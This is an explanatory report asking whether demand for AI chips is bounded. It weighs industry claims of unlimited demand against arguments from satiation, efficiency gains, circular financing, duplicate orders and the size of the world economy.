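# Is demand for AI chips bounded? Cluster growth, the competition for GPUs and the effect of efficiency gains

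## What it would mean for demand for AI chips to have a limit

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic used in AI, chiefly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon designs Trainium chips. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, AI developers have bought several times more computing power each year, and both sellers and buyers still report shortages. Whether this demand has a limit affects how many chip factories and power stations are worth building, and how fast AI can continue to develop.

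*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies AI chips by features such as circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, memory fast enough to feed those circuits, and support for the short number formats common in AI work. Developers typically network thousands of these chips into a cluster, usually at one site, so they can all work on the same job. The largest cluster that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, held 200,000 Nvidia chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power.

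Counting chips is misleading because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps statistics on AI, therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia GPU that first shipped in late 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations per second in a chip's specification by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, is equivalent to about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's later GB200 to 2.53. Because specifications give peak speeds, the unit works well for adding up stocks of chips but less well for predicting how fast a particular job will run.

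Developers use this computing power, or compute, for research, training and inference. Research means experiments with new methods, often on small models. Training produces the model that the company will release, and inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the final training run at less than half of what developers spend on research and training together. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference depends on customer demand, while research and training depend on a company's plans and its access to money, so one could level off while the other kept growing.

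### Needs, wants, sales and running chips

Claims about "demand" for chips often concern four different quantities.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI compute, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, serving them takes close to 100 times the compute. The same article cites a July 2025 projection by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the US AI sector will need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028 to keep its global lead. Both are technical estimates of what a goal would require. Because neither includes a price, neither is evidence that anyone will pay for that much capacity.

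Economists define demand as a schedule of the quantities buyers would purchase at each possible price. Most of that schedule can't be observed, because the market has only one price at a time.

Sales are easier to observe, but most chip makers do not publish unit numbers. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales by dividing its reported revenue by estimated average prices. These estimates can be checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. An error of about 15 percent for Blackwell is tolerable when studying a market that multiplies every year, but it would hide a mild slowdown.

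Fewer AI chips are running than have been sold, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after sale, about 16 million were running by then; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. Between a fifth and two fifths of all the AI compute ever sold was therefore not yet running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of that hardware. It rents from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, whose chip orders already cover OpenAI's needs, so adding OpenAI's demand to theirs would count it twice.

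### Why "unbounded" needs a sharper sense

Economists describe how strongly buyers react to price by the price elasticity of demand:

elasticity = percentage rise in the quantity wanted ÷ percentage fall in the price

If a 10 percent price cut raises the quantity buyers want by 5 percent, the elasticity is 0.5 and buyers spend less in total. If the elasticity is above 1, a price cut raises total spending.

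The price elasticity of demand for AI is hard to measure. OpenRouter resells access to hundreds of AI models and charges by the token, a fragment of text. *State of AI* (2026) compares these models and finds that a price 10 percent lower goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. But more expensive models tend to be better, which increases their use, so this correlation is weak evidence of what would happen if a given model became cheaper. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares sellers of the same model, which holds quality fixed, and finds a short-run elasticity just above 1. Part of that is customers moving to a cheaper seller, which doesn't increase total use.

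The third figure, an elasticity of about 3, comes from a crude calculation over time that attributes all the growth in token use to falling prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 70 percent a year. OpenRouter's traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. But cheaper tokens don't explain the whole rise. New customers also arrived in those years, along with software agents that work through long tasks unattended, and the models became able to do things that were not available at any price in 2024.

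The demand curve slopes downward, and it can also shift. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) combines both effects in one equation, in which the price at which buyers will take a given number of tokens falls as that number grows and rises with the model's quality. One parameter sets how quickly further gains in quality stop adding to what buyers will pay.

Taken literally, "unbounded demand" is false, because at any positive price buyers can spend only what they have or can borrow. An H100 at $2 an hour, near the rate that Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid in 2024, costs about $17,500 a year. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. If humanity spent all of it on compute at that price, it could rent just under six billion H100s, nearly 300 times what makers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every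 year, it would reach that level in a little over five years.

On a weaker reading, demand has a limit if the quantity of chips wanted stays finite as the price falls to zero. The quantity grows without end if it follows Q = A/p^e, where p is the price, e the elasticity and A a constant, but stops at S, even when chips are free, if it follows Q = S − bp. Present prices are so far from zero that both formulas can fit the observed data, so the data can't show whether demand has this kind of limit.

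Evidence can only show whether the quantity of chips that buyers want at current prices is starting to level off. If it is not, demand may still have a limit that purchases have not yet come near.

### What could stop the growth

**Satiation** means that buyers have all the compute they can use and would not buy more at a lower price. Demand for some individual tasks may already be close to this point. On OpenRouter, translation and trivia are both cheap and little used, and *State of AI* suggests that such tasks may be more or less solved. A company has a limited number of pages to translate. Total demand can still grow if new tasks emerge faster than demand for existing ones is satisfied.

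Demand could be limited by earnings, if buyers could use more chips but the extra use would not repay its cost. Someone who rents an H100 for a year at $17,500 has to get more than that out of it, in revenue or saved labour, or at least expect to. Not all current use would meet this condition. Heim points out that a $20 monthly subscription often uses more compute than $20 can buy. Such subscribers pay nothing extra per request until they reach a usage cap, so heavy use under flat rates overstates how much people would use if they had to pay the full cost.

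Demand for training chips depends largely on how long a model keeps earning. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within twelve weeks and is down 96 percent after a year, mostly because rivals release better models. But the market grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so the median leading model still on sale after that year earned nearly as much as before. Without that growth, the same loss of share would have eliminated almost all of its revenue. Earnings therefore limit training less while the market is growing, and that limit could tighten abruptly when growth slows.

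Budgets can limit demand even when buying more chips would be profitable, because a buyer can run out of cash and be unable to borrow more. In May 2026, Epoch AI observed that capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers) was taking up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies that lead data center construction.

When factories, memory makers or power grids cannot deliver as much as buyers would pay for, the shortage limits sales but not demand. Demand may well have a ceiling above the quantity supplied, but nobody reaches or observes it while supply falls short.

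Parts of the chip market do not follow the textbook pattern, in which a shortage raises the price until demand no longer exceeds supply. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's chief executive agreed that GPUs were scarce ("We have a shortage of GPUs") and denied ever selling to the highest bidder. Huang said that Nvidia keeps to its quoted price when demand rises and fills orders first in, first out, except that a customer whose data center is not ready may have to let others go ahead. As a seller, Huang benefits when people believe chips are scarce, but a fixed price combined with a queue would let unmet demand build up without showing in the price.

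AI developers ration their customers' use in a similar way. In March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Claude were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Heim thinks these companies would rather limit use than raise prices, for now. Rental prices are more flexible. Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent in 2026 by May.

### What sales figures leave out

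Suppose makers deliver 100 chips in one year, while buyers want 150 at the going price. The next year makers deliver 250 and buyers want 400. Sales have grown 2.5 times, the number of chips buyers want has grown 2.7 times, and unmet demand has tripled from 50 chips to 150.

Now suppose buyers had wanted exactly 100 chips and then exactly 250. The sales record would be identical, again with 2.5-fold growth, but no buyers would be waiting.

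The same sales figures also fit a less comfortable history, in which buyers want 150 chips in the first year and 250 in the second. Sales still grow 2.5 times, but demand rises by only two thirds, and the rest of the growth comes from working off the backlog. In the third year, sales can grow no faster than demand. An investor who took 2.5 times as the growth rate of demand would expect too much growth that year, and could not have discovered the mistake from the sales figures alone.

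Sales equal the smaller of the quantity wanted and the quantity available. Statisticians call such data censored. Mersereau (2015) describes this problem in retail, where a shop cannot sell more than it has in stock, so its sales can understate what customers wanted. The inventory models in *Bounds and Heuristics for Optimal Bayesian Inventory Control with Unobserved Lost Sales* assume that a customer who finds the shelf empty leaves without any record of the lost sale. Chip buyers leave more of a record, since many of them place an order and wait.

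The size of the unmet demand also depends on the price, so a shortage partly reflects how sellers set prices. In the example, 150 buyers go without at the going price. With an elasticity of 1, a price 60 percent higher would cut the quantity wanted from 400 to 250 and eliminate the shortage. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price would have to rise to about 2.6 times its old level to do the same.

If a shop has stock left at closing time, its sales that day equal demand. If it sells out, sales are only a lower bound on demand. The nearest equivalent to leftover stock here is idle chips, but a chip can be idle because nobody wants it or because its data center has no power yet. Order books can overstate or understate demand. A buyer who fears a long queue may order more than it needs and cancel later, and a buyer who has given up places no order. Heim adds that developers cannot forecast their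 own needs well, and that those who overbuild have spent huge sums on unused capacity.

No single indicator is conclusive, but each limit would produce a different combination of signs. Prices in the table below are hourly rental prices, and each row assumes that only the named limit applies.

| Limit | Prices | Waiting lists | Idle chips | Orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satiation | Fall, and the fall brings little extra use | Vanish | Many, even at low prices | Shrink towards replacement of old chips |
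| Earnings | Fall until use pays again | Vanish at the old price | Many at first, fewer once prices drop | Buyers cancel or postpone as returns disappoint |
| Budgets | Hold or rise, since use still pays | Persist for rentals, shorten for purchases | Few | Level off or fall when credit tightens |
| Supply | Rise, or stay fixed where sellers ration | Lengthen | Few, apart from chips awaiting power or installation | Exceed deliveries |

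## The case that demand has no ceiling in sight

Several people who run or study the companies behind the AI boom argue that, for years to come, buyers will want more chips than factories can make. They give five reasons: more compute makes AI better, agents use far more of it than chatbots, falling prices open up new uses, AI research can use any spare compute, and wage budgets are far larger than software budgets.

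### What they claim and what they sell

The claim can be the modest one that demand will not level off within the next few years, or the stronger one that it never will.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, comes closest to claiming that demand has no ceiling. At a conference in June 2026, he said that the world will not have enough compute for everyone who wants it, and gave no date, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. But the numbers he has given are finite. In a CNBC interview covered by TechRadar, he put the world's eventual need at "10 billion GPUs". In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from spring 2026, he called one GPU per person "a good baseline" but admitted that the industry was talking about 10 million or perhaps 50 million. All of world output could rent only about six billion H100s at $2 an hour, so the world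 could not pay for ten billion at present prices.

Others claim only that no limit is in sight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future" in *Three Observations* (2025). *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) predicts that demand for tokens will "far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future". Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote in March 2026 that the industry was a few hundred billion dollars into a buildout that would take trillions, according to Fortune (2026). *What AI bubble?* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said annual spending on AI infrastructure could reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by 2029 or 2030. Even Nvidia's management expects the company's growth to slow, from 103 percent in the latest quarter to roughly 75 percent in the fiscal year that ends in January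 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

In February 2026, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a "single digit %" every day, as quoted in PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). He was speaking only about the present, and growth at that rate couldn't last long. At 1 percent a day, the gap would be 38 times as large after a year, and at 9 percent it would be about 46 trillion times as large.

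All of these speakers gain if others believe them. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in the year, much of it for infrastructure, and needs investors to believe that customers will use that infrastructure. Google sells access to its Gemini models, and Kilpatrick has had to explain to subscribers why they could make so few requests. In The Decoder's *"Massive growth" is pushing Google's AI infrastructure to its limits*, he blamed fully loaded chips.

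Dylan Patel, who co-wrote *AI Value Capture*, founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The firm sells research to institutional clients, and companies in the industry have donated more than $50 million of hardware for its benchmarks, according to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. SemiAnalysis also spends heavily on AI, so it would gain from lower prices.

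### Better models from more compute

Developers have found that a model's performance improves predictably as they add compute, a pattern they call a scaling law. Nvidia told investors in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that three scaling laws "remain intact". They cover initial training, the further training that follows, and inference, where a model computes for longer before it answers.

Altman says a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it. A developer can therefore "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", but each equal gain costs ten times as much as the last. Whether the next gain is worth buying depends on how fast value rises with intelligence.

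Suppose $1 million of compute produces a model worth $20 million, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the value by five. A model trained with $10 billion of compute is then worth $12.5 billion, a profit of $2.5 billion, but one trained with $100 billion is worth $62.5 billion, a loss of $37.5 billion. If each tenfold increase multiplied the value by twelve instead, every increase would be profitable. Demand for training compute therefore has a ceiling if value grows more slowly than compute. Altman asserts that the value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially", which would remove the ceiling, but he offers no measurements to support this.

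Those who see no ceiling on demand point to what customers pay. Anthropic announced its Mythos model at five times the price of its regular Opus model, and Nishball and colleagues say they would pay six times more again for a faster version. Analyst Dylan Patel puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt (Patel, 2026, *Dylan Patel*). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reports that the company's compute grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts between 2023 and 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to over $20 billion (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*).

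Steady revenue of $10 billion per gigawatt is consistent with compute holding sales back, but also with a company buying compute to match its expected sales. Friar concedes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of use. Average revenue is also a poor guide to what the next megawatt would earn. Dylan Patel expects rising prices to drive out startups that create little value with their tokens. Extra capacity would serve those startups, and they would pay less for it.

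### Agents that work for hours

An agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, because it plans, runs tools, checks the results and tries again. One job may take millions of tokens. The software engineer Alderson estimated in early 2026 that moving from occasional questions to coding agents had raised his daily use about 50-fold in three years. Brockman counted only 10 million to 20 million users of agents in June 2026, against about a billion for ChatGPT. If the rest of ChatGPT's users took up agents, demand would rise steeply even without new customers.

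Huang says "compute is revenues" because a provider can't generate tokens without compute and can't grow without tokens. That holds only if someone pays for the tokens. Fortune (2026) reports Huang's idea of giving Nvidia's engineers token budgets worth about half their base pay. Such budgets would create a good deal of demand, but they would also limit how much each engineer could spend on tokens.

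Token counts overstate the compute that agents need. An agent rereads the same files and instructions at every step, and providers store the results of most of this processing to avoid repeating it. Nishball and colleagues report about 300 input tokens for each output token in their own coding work, with over 90 percent of the input read from storage. They estimate an average price of $0.99 per million tokens, compared with list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output.

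Agents can also waste tokens, and developers are cutting the waste. Friar (2026) says in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a record score on a coding index with 54 percent fewer output tokens than another leading model. With a reduction that large, customers would have to give agents 2.2 times as much work to keep output tokens level. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, thinks they will: "We're outrunning the efficiency improvements in our appetite". But he expects companies to reserve the most expensive models for managing and reviewing work and to leave most of the labor to cheaper ones.

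### Cheaper AI and new uses

Altman estimated in 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and said that lower prices lead to much more use. Friar calls this the Jevons paradox, the idea that greater efficiency can raise total consumption of a resource by making more uses worthwhile. With cheaper AI, a company could review every contract or prepare a tailored analysis for every customer.

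Higher use alone doesn't support this argument, because spending grows only if the elasticity is above 1. Some of Friar's examples also have natural limits, because a company has only so many contracts. Dylan Patel's examples have a similar problem. One of his colleagues used AI to map every power plant and major transmission line in the United States within weeks, at up to $6,000 a day, but keeping the map current should cost much less.

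In a podcast transcript published by Versolexis, Patel says that new abilities drive demand and that customers have little interest in old models even at a hundredth of their former price. An economist at SemiAnalysis graded about 2,000 work tasks and judged that AI could do about 3 percent of them. If that estimate is right and models keep improving, new uses are unlikely to run out within a few years, though the estimate doesn't show that they never will.

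### AI research as a use for spare compute

AI developers can run as many research experiments as they have chips for, with or without customers. If public demand for AI fell, they could use the freed chips for research. Altman (2025) considers faster AI research perhaps the most significant use of advanced AI, and imagines a decade's research done in a year or a month. Agents that write and run experiments also mean that research is no longer limited by the number of staff available.

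OpenAI's experience suggests this demand is real. Brockman says the company has been short of compute internally for years and that its most intense discussions are about who gets it. When an image generator became unexpectedly popular in March 2025, OpenAI moved chips from research to serve users, which Brockman described in Gizmodo as "sacrificing the future for the present".

Compute is only one ingredient of research. If progress depended equally on compute and good ideas, growing with the square root of each, quadrupling compute alone would only double progress. Dylan Patel says that AI has made carrying out an idea easy, and that only good ideas now justify the spending. People still make many of the decisions about how to use tokens, but he expects models to be able to choose the most valuable uses within three or four years. If they can, extra compute would also supply ideas, and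 a shortage of ideas would limit research less.

Money is a harder problem for this premise. Running a mediocre experiment on a chip that would otherwise sit idle costs little, but renting another H100 costs about $17,500 a year. Research can therefore keep existing chips in use without justifying orders for more. Dylan Patel notes that developers increasingly fund themselves from revenue. A slump in customer demand would then shrink their research budgets just as it left more chips idle. Investors could make up the shortfall if they expected the research to pay off later.

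### Labor as the budget

Fintool reports that at a Cisco event in early 2026, Huang compared an IT industry of about $1 trillion with a world economy of about $100 trillion. He argued that earlier technology companies sold tools, while AI companies will sell "augmented labor". Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says the future workforce will be a mix*, reports a more restrained estimate from Huang of trillions of dollars for the potential market for agents' labor. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis was spending at a rate of $7 million a year on Anthropic's coding agent, compared with about $25 million on salaries.

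World output includes profits and rents as well as wages, so $100 trillion overstates the labor budget. Replacing labor with AI also shrinks that budget. Suppose a report takes $1,000 of labor and an agent can write it for $10. If competition pushes the price down towards $10, AI companies collect $10 of the old $1,000, and customers would have to buy 100 times as many reports to restore the original spending. SemiAnalysis uses the term "phantom GDP" for output that rises while its measured value falls. Altman likewise expects the prices of many goods to fall dramatically and warns that the balance of power between capital and labor could suffer.

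Nishball and colleagues reply that competition won't push prices down that far, because no developer has enough compute to serve the whole market. Each can therefore charge according to the value of the work its models do. This argument would weaken if chip supply caught up with demand.

Another reply is that people will buy more work instead of the same work for less. Dylan Patel says that SemiAnalysis has grown faster and hired more slowly, without having to choose between staff and AI. A small firm can do this by taking customers from rivals, but an entire economy cannot. Altman argues more broadly that people have always found new things to want. Patel forecasts that running AI models will become a much bigger business than oil and amount to "many percentage points" of GDP. In a $100 trillion economy, each point is worth $1 trillion a year.

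## The case that demand has a ceiling

People who expect demand for AI chips to stop growing give different reasons. Some think models will soon be good enough for most buyers, or that better methods will make most of today's chips unnecessary. Others think chip purchases far exceed what users pay for AI, and that investors cover the difference. There is also the arithmetical argument that AI spending can't keep doubling in an economy that grows by a few percent a year.

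### Good enough for most work

An undated essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that software needs only human-level ability to take over most of today's jobs, because people, whose intelligence is limited, already do them. The author expects freely available models to reach that level soon, if they haven't already. A developer has to train such a model only once, and adapting it to a particular business is cheap. Most companies would then have little reason to pay for anything better, and developers would buy fewer chips for training.

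The author cites the personal computer as a precedent. In the 1990s, new software kept making existing machines feel slow, and people wanted a computer with "Intel Inside", the processor maker's slogan. Then processors became faster than most people's software required. Most people were browsing the web, watching videos and reading email, which need a limited amount of computing, so they no longer felt pressure to upgrade.

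If AI follows the same path, demand for training chips will plateau. The essay predicts that inference will keep growing and move onto phones and laptops, which would need new chips. Total demand could therefore keep rising even as large data centers' share of it falls.

One weakness in the comparison with Intel is that AI agents need less human attention than personal computers did. A personal computer did little unless someone was sitting at it, which limited how much computing people could use. Agents can work all night, and one person can supervise several. A company that gets human-level work for a tenth of a salary may order ten times as much of it, and that would require more chips even if nobody trains a better model.

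Buyers also don't yet behave as if older models were good enough. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models on OpenRouter soon lose customers to better rivals. OpenRouter's customers are largely developers, who switch more easily than an insurance company would, so the finding may not hold for the whole market. But as long as buyers keep switching to better, more expensive models when their current ones can already do the work, satiation isn't limiting demand.

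### Chips that make up for waste

OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* first argues that developers use methods that waste compute. If a new version of an algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, 90 percent of the compute in the old version was waste. Developers have tolerated this waste because they are racing each other. A developer that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million chooses the faster option, because the leader attracts the best staff, investors and customers.

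GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used its whole network for every token. The author compares it to a librarian who reads every book in the building before answering a question about chess. Many newer models use only some sections of the network for each token, and the author thinks future models could be far more selective. Developers also retrain models from scratch to add new abilities. A small, lasting core that handles reasoning and looks up facts elsewhere could make most of that retraining unnecessary.

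The author estimates that more selective models would cut compute by a factor of at least 4,000 and smaller networks by a factor of at least 10. Ending retraining would cut it by another factor of 3.5, because training takes about five sevenths of the compute. Multiplied together, these savings come to a factor of 140,000, and the high estimate is about 5.5 billion. The largest factor comes from counting the books in libraries, and the author admits that the estimate rests on intuition, so neither total is a reliable forecast. But the argument holds with far smaller savings, since a tenfold gain would empty many data centers if use stayed the same.

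New software can spread within days, while new chips take months to install. The author therefore expects sudden drops in demand.

Whether chip demand falls depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. Suppose a new method cuts the compute for each task to a tenth, and prices fall by the same proportion. With a price elasticity of 0.5, use rises about 3.2-fold and providers need 68 percent fewer chips. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises about 32-fold and providers need more than three times as many chips. The OpenMined author concedes that greater efficiency also makes each chip more productive.

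One of the essay's main signs of change is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's total compute kept growing in 2025, the year it released both models. If chip orders keep rising after efficient methods have spread through the industry, the waste argument is wrong about demand, even if the waste is real.

### Purchases ahead of revenue

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated that the AI infrastructure bought in 2023 and 2024 will give investors a good return only if customers buy roughly $800 billion of AI products during its lifetime (IEEE ComSoc, *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*, 2025). The consultancy Bain calculated in September 2025 that spending on AI infrastructure would require $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030. Actual revenue is much smaller. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data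 Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate of $40 billion for consumer spending on AI in 2026.

In *The AI Demand Bubble*, the technology writer Ed Zitron infers from analysts' revenue estimates that there is little demand for AI compute beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which lose money. Barclays estimates that the two companies account for 73 percent of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026, and Wells Fargo puts their share of Microsoft's at 70 percent or more. UBS has a lower figure for Amazon, 59 percent, but expects the two to supply nearly half of all Google Cloud revenue in 2027.

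Investors pay for much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Zitron, in *Don't Look Up*, puts the two companies' combined compute spending in 2026 at about $100 billion and reports that they raised $217 billion in the first half of the year. Some of that money came from the companies that rent them chips. Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and Google has put $10 billion into Anthropic and may add $30 billion more.

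In late 2025, the economist Storm argued in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that users would never pay enough to replace investors' funding. Only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users were paying subscribers. A Chinese model cost $0.14 per million tokens, while an OpenAI model that Storm considered no better value cost $7.50. Storm also argued that falling token prices don't help, because each request uses more tokens. The price per million tokens fell from $20 to $0.40, but a typical business query grew from under 220 tokens to about 22,000, so each query costs about twice as much as before. If competition keeps developers from passing that increase on to users, growing use will add to their losses.

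### How suppliers finance their own customers

Critics call some of the industry's deals circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer uses the money to rent compute from a cloud company, which uses it to buy the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, though no outside customer has paid anything yet. Its profits also rise, because it received shares in return for the investment and so doesn't record it as a cost.

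This was an ordinary investment if the developer later finds enough paying users, but otherwise the chipmaker loses both a customer and the value of its shares in the developer.

Nvidia (2026) reported $99 billion of equity investments in July 2026 and had promised another $25 billion. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments for data centers in Ohio that OpenAI will lease and fill with Nvidia hardware. It has also promised to rent $36 billion of capacity, typically over six years, from cloud companies that buy its products, though it will pay less if those companies find other customers. Nvidia says these buyers have plenty of demand and lack only the credit to expand.

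These sums are large, but they can't explain all of Nvidia's sales. Its data center revenue was $164 billion in the six months to July 2026. Even if all $99 billion had come back as orders within those six months, about two fifths of the revenue would still have come from elsewhere. Zitron's *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)* says that Nvidia funds most of its biggest customers, yet it attributes 50 to 60 percent of Nvidia's GPU sales to hyperscalers. Those companies can draw on large businesses of their own.

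Critics most often cite the telecom boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that it resembles the AI boom more closely than the dot-com bubble in website shares does, because telecom companies built a great deal of physical infrastructure. Equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Alcatel lent their customers the money to buy their products. McKinsey estimated that the nine largest suppliers had $25 billion at risk in this way, according to the journalist Peterson (2001). Lucent had offered $2 billion of credit to Winstar, a broadband company that went bankrupt in April 2001. Nokia lost more than $3 billion of its market value on the day investors learned that a Turkish customer had defaulted on a $719 million loan. Unsold equipment piled up as telephone companies cut their budgets, according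 to CNN Money (2001).

Nvidia relies less on direct loans. Zitron's *The Hater's Guide To NVIDIA (Part 2)* describes how Nvidia invests in small cloud companies, rents from them and backs their leases, which helps them borrow from banks and funds. Those lenders would bear much of the loss if the cloud companies failed. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) warns that a shortfall in AI revenue could hit chipmakers, developers, cloud companies and lenders at once.

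### How shortages inflate orders

A shortage can make demand look larger than it is. Suppose a company needs 100 network switches and expects a long wait. It orders 100 from each of two distributors, takes whichever delivery comes first and cancels the other. The manufacturer sees demand for 200 and expands production. As deliveries speed up, customers cancel their duplicates and stop placing new ones, so the order book shrinks just as the extra capacity is ready. The manufacturer may also mistake the cancellations for sales lost to slow delivery, which gives it another reason to expand.

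Cisco, which made much of the equipment behind the early internet, made this mistake. According to MHL News, it stockpiled components and helped its contractors buy more, until the backlog disappeared. In April 2001 Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory and cut 8,500 jobs. Erica Plambeck of Stanford, who modeled the problem with Mor Armony, thinks Cisco would have lost much less if it had allowed for double orders. In one of their examples, a manufacturer that ignores duplicates builds 20 percent too much capacity. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Cisco also had to compete with barely used Cisco equipment that failed internet companies were selling on eBay.

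Errors of this kind tend to grow as orders pass from retailers to manufacturers to suppliers, a pattern economists call the bullwhip effect. In *The AI Bullwhip*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) sees this effect in AI hardware, where shortages have spread from GPUs to memory, ordinary processors and disks.

The clearest evidence of duplicate orders in AI comes from requests for electricity. MacCarthy describes "phantom" data centers, for which companies file the same power request with several utilities, and says new rules have begun to clear them from the waiting lists. There is less evidence of duplicate chip orders. Nvidia sells much of its output to a few very large buyers, whose orders should be easier to check than those Cisco received through distributors from thousands of customers. But Nvidia also has more to lose, because its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion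 to $279 billion in the three months to July 2026.

Buyers can also order too many chips without placing duplicate orders. Cahn, in *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, describes hyperscalers stockpiling GPUs for fear of falling behind, instead of waiting for customers to appear. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, goes much further and attributes almost all of Nvidia's growth to speculative purchases of chips that take years to install.

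### Why this argument predicts a crash

If investors lost confidence, developers would have to rent less compute, clouds would cancel orders, and chipmakers' shares would fall, which would make it even harder for developers to raise money. Cahn calls the current balance fragile because demand along the whole supply chain would drop if the hyperscalers cut back. MacCarthy expects a glut followed by a recession, as happened with railroads and internet cables.

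TechCentral.ie points out that unused cables can wait in the ground until traffic catches up, while servers lose value every year. That makes overbuilding costlier for data center owners, but it could also shorten the slump for chipmakers after a glut, because buyers would need replacements sooner.

The best reply to the comparison with the telecom crash is that AI companies are still short of capacity. Telecom companies spent about $2 trillion between 1995 and 2000, partly because executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three to four months. By 2002, only 2.7 percent of the fiber they had laid was in use, according to Alderson in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*. For AI, MacCarthy cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for new data center capacity will exceed supply by 5 gigawatts in 2027 and by 18 in 2028. If that is right, any glut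 is at least a few years away.

Zitron's point about concentration is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of what they make from rented chips to other people, or use it to build the next product. Bakeries likewise buy most of the world's bread flour, but that doesn't mean few people want bread. MacCarthy reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, as Zitron assumes, that revenue would pay for about two thirds of six months' compute. Anthropic also has to pay its staff, so it still depends on investors, but far less than it would without customers.

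Zitron has said the spending would look sensible if several more companies bought compute on the scale of OpenAI and Anthropic, and if Microsoft and Google saw dramatic revenue growth from their office software. A simpler test is whether developers' revenue from customers grows to cover their whole compute bill. If it does so while chip purchases are still growing, the main premise of the case for a crash no longer holds.

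### Spending meets the size of the economy

Growth in AI spending would have to slow down even if buyers always wanted more AI and every chip paid for itself. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending roughly $750 billion on capital projects in 2026, almost all of it for AI, according to MacCarthy. The table shows how long that spending would take to reach various shares of world output, which is rounded to $100 trillion.

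| Share of world output | If spending doubles every year | If spending doubles every two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 5 percent | 2.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 percent | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 100 percent | 7.1 years | 14.1 years |

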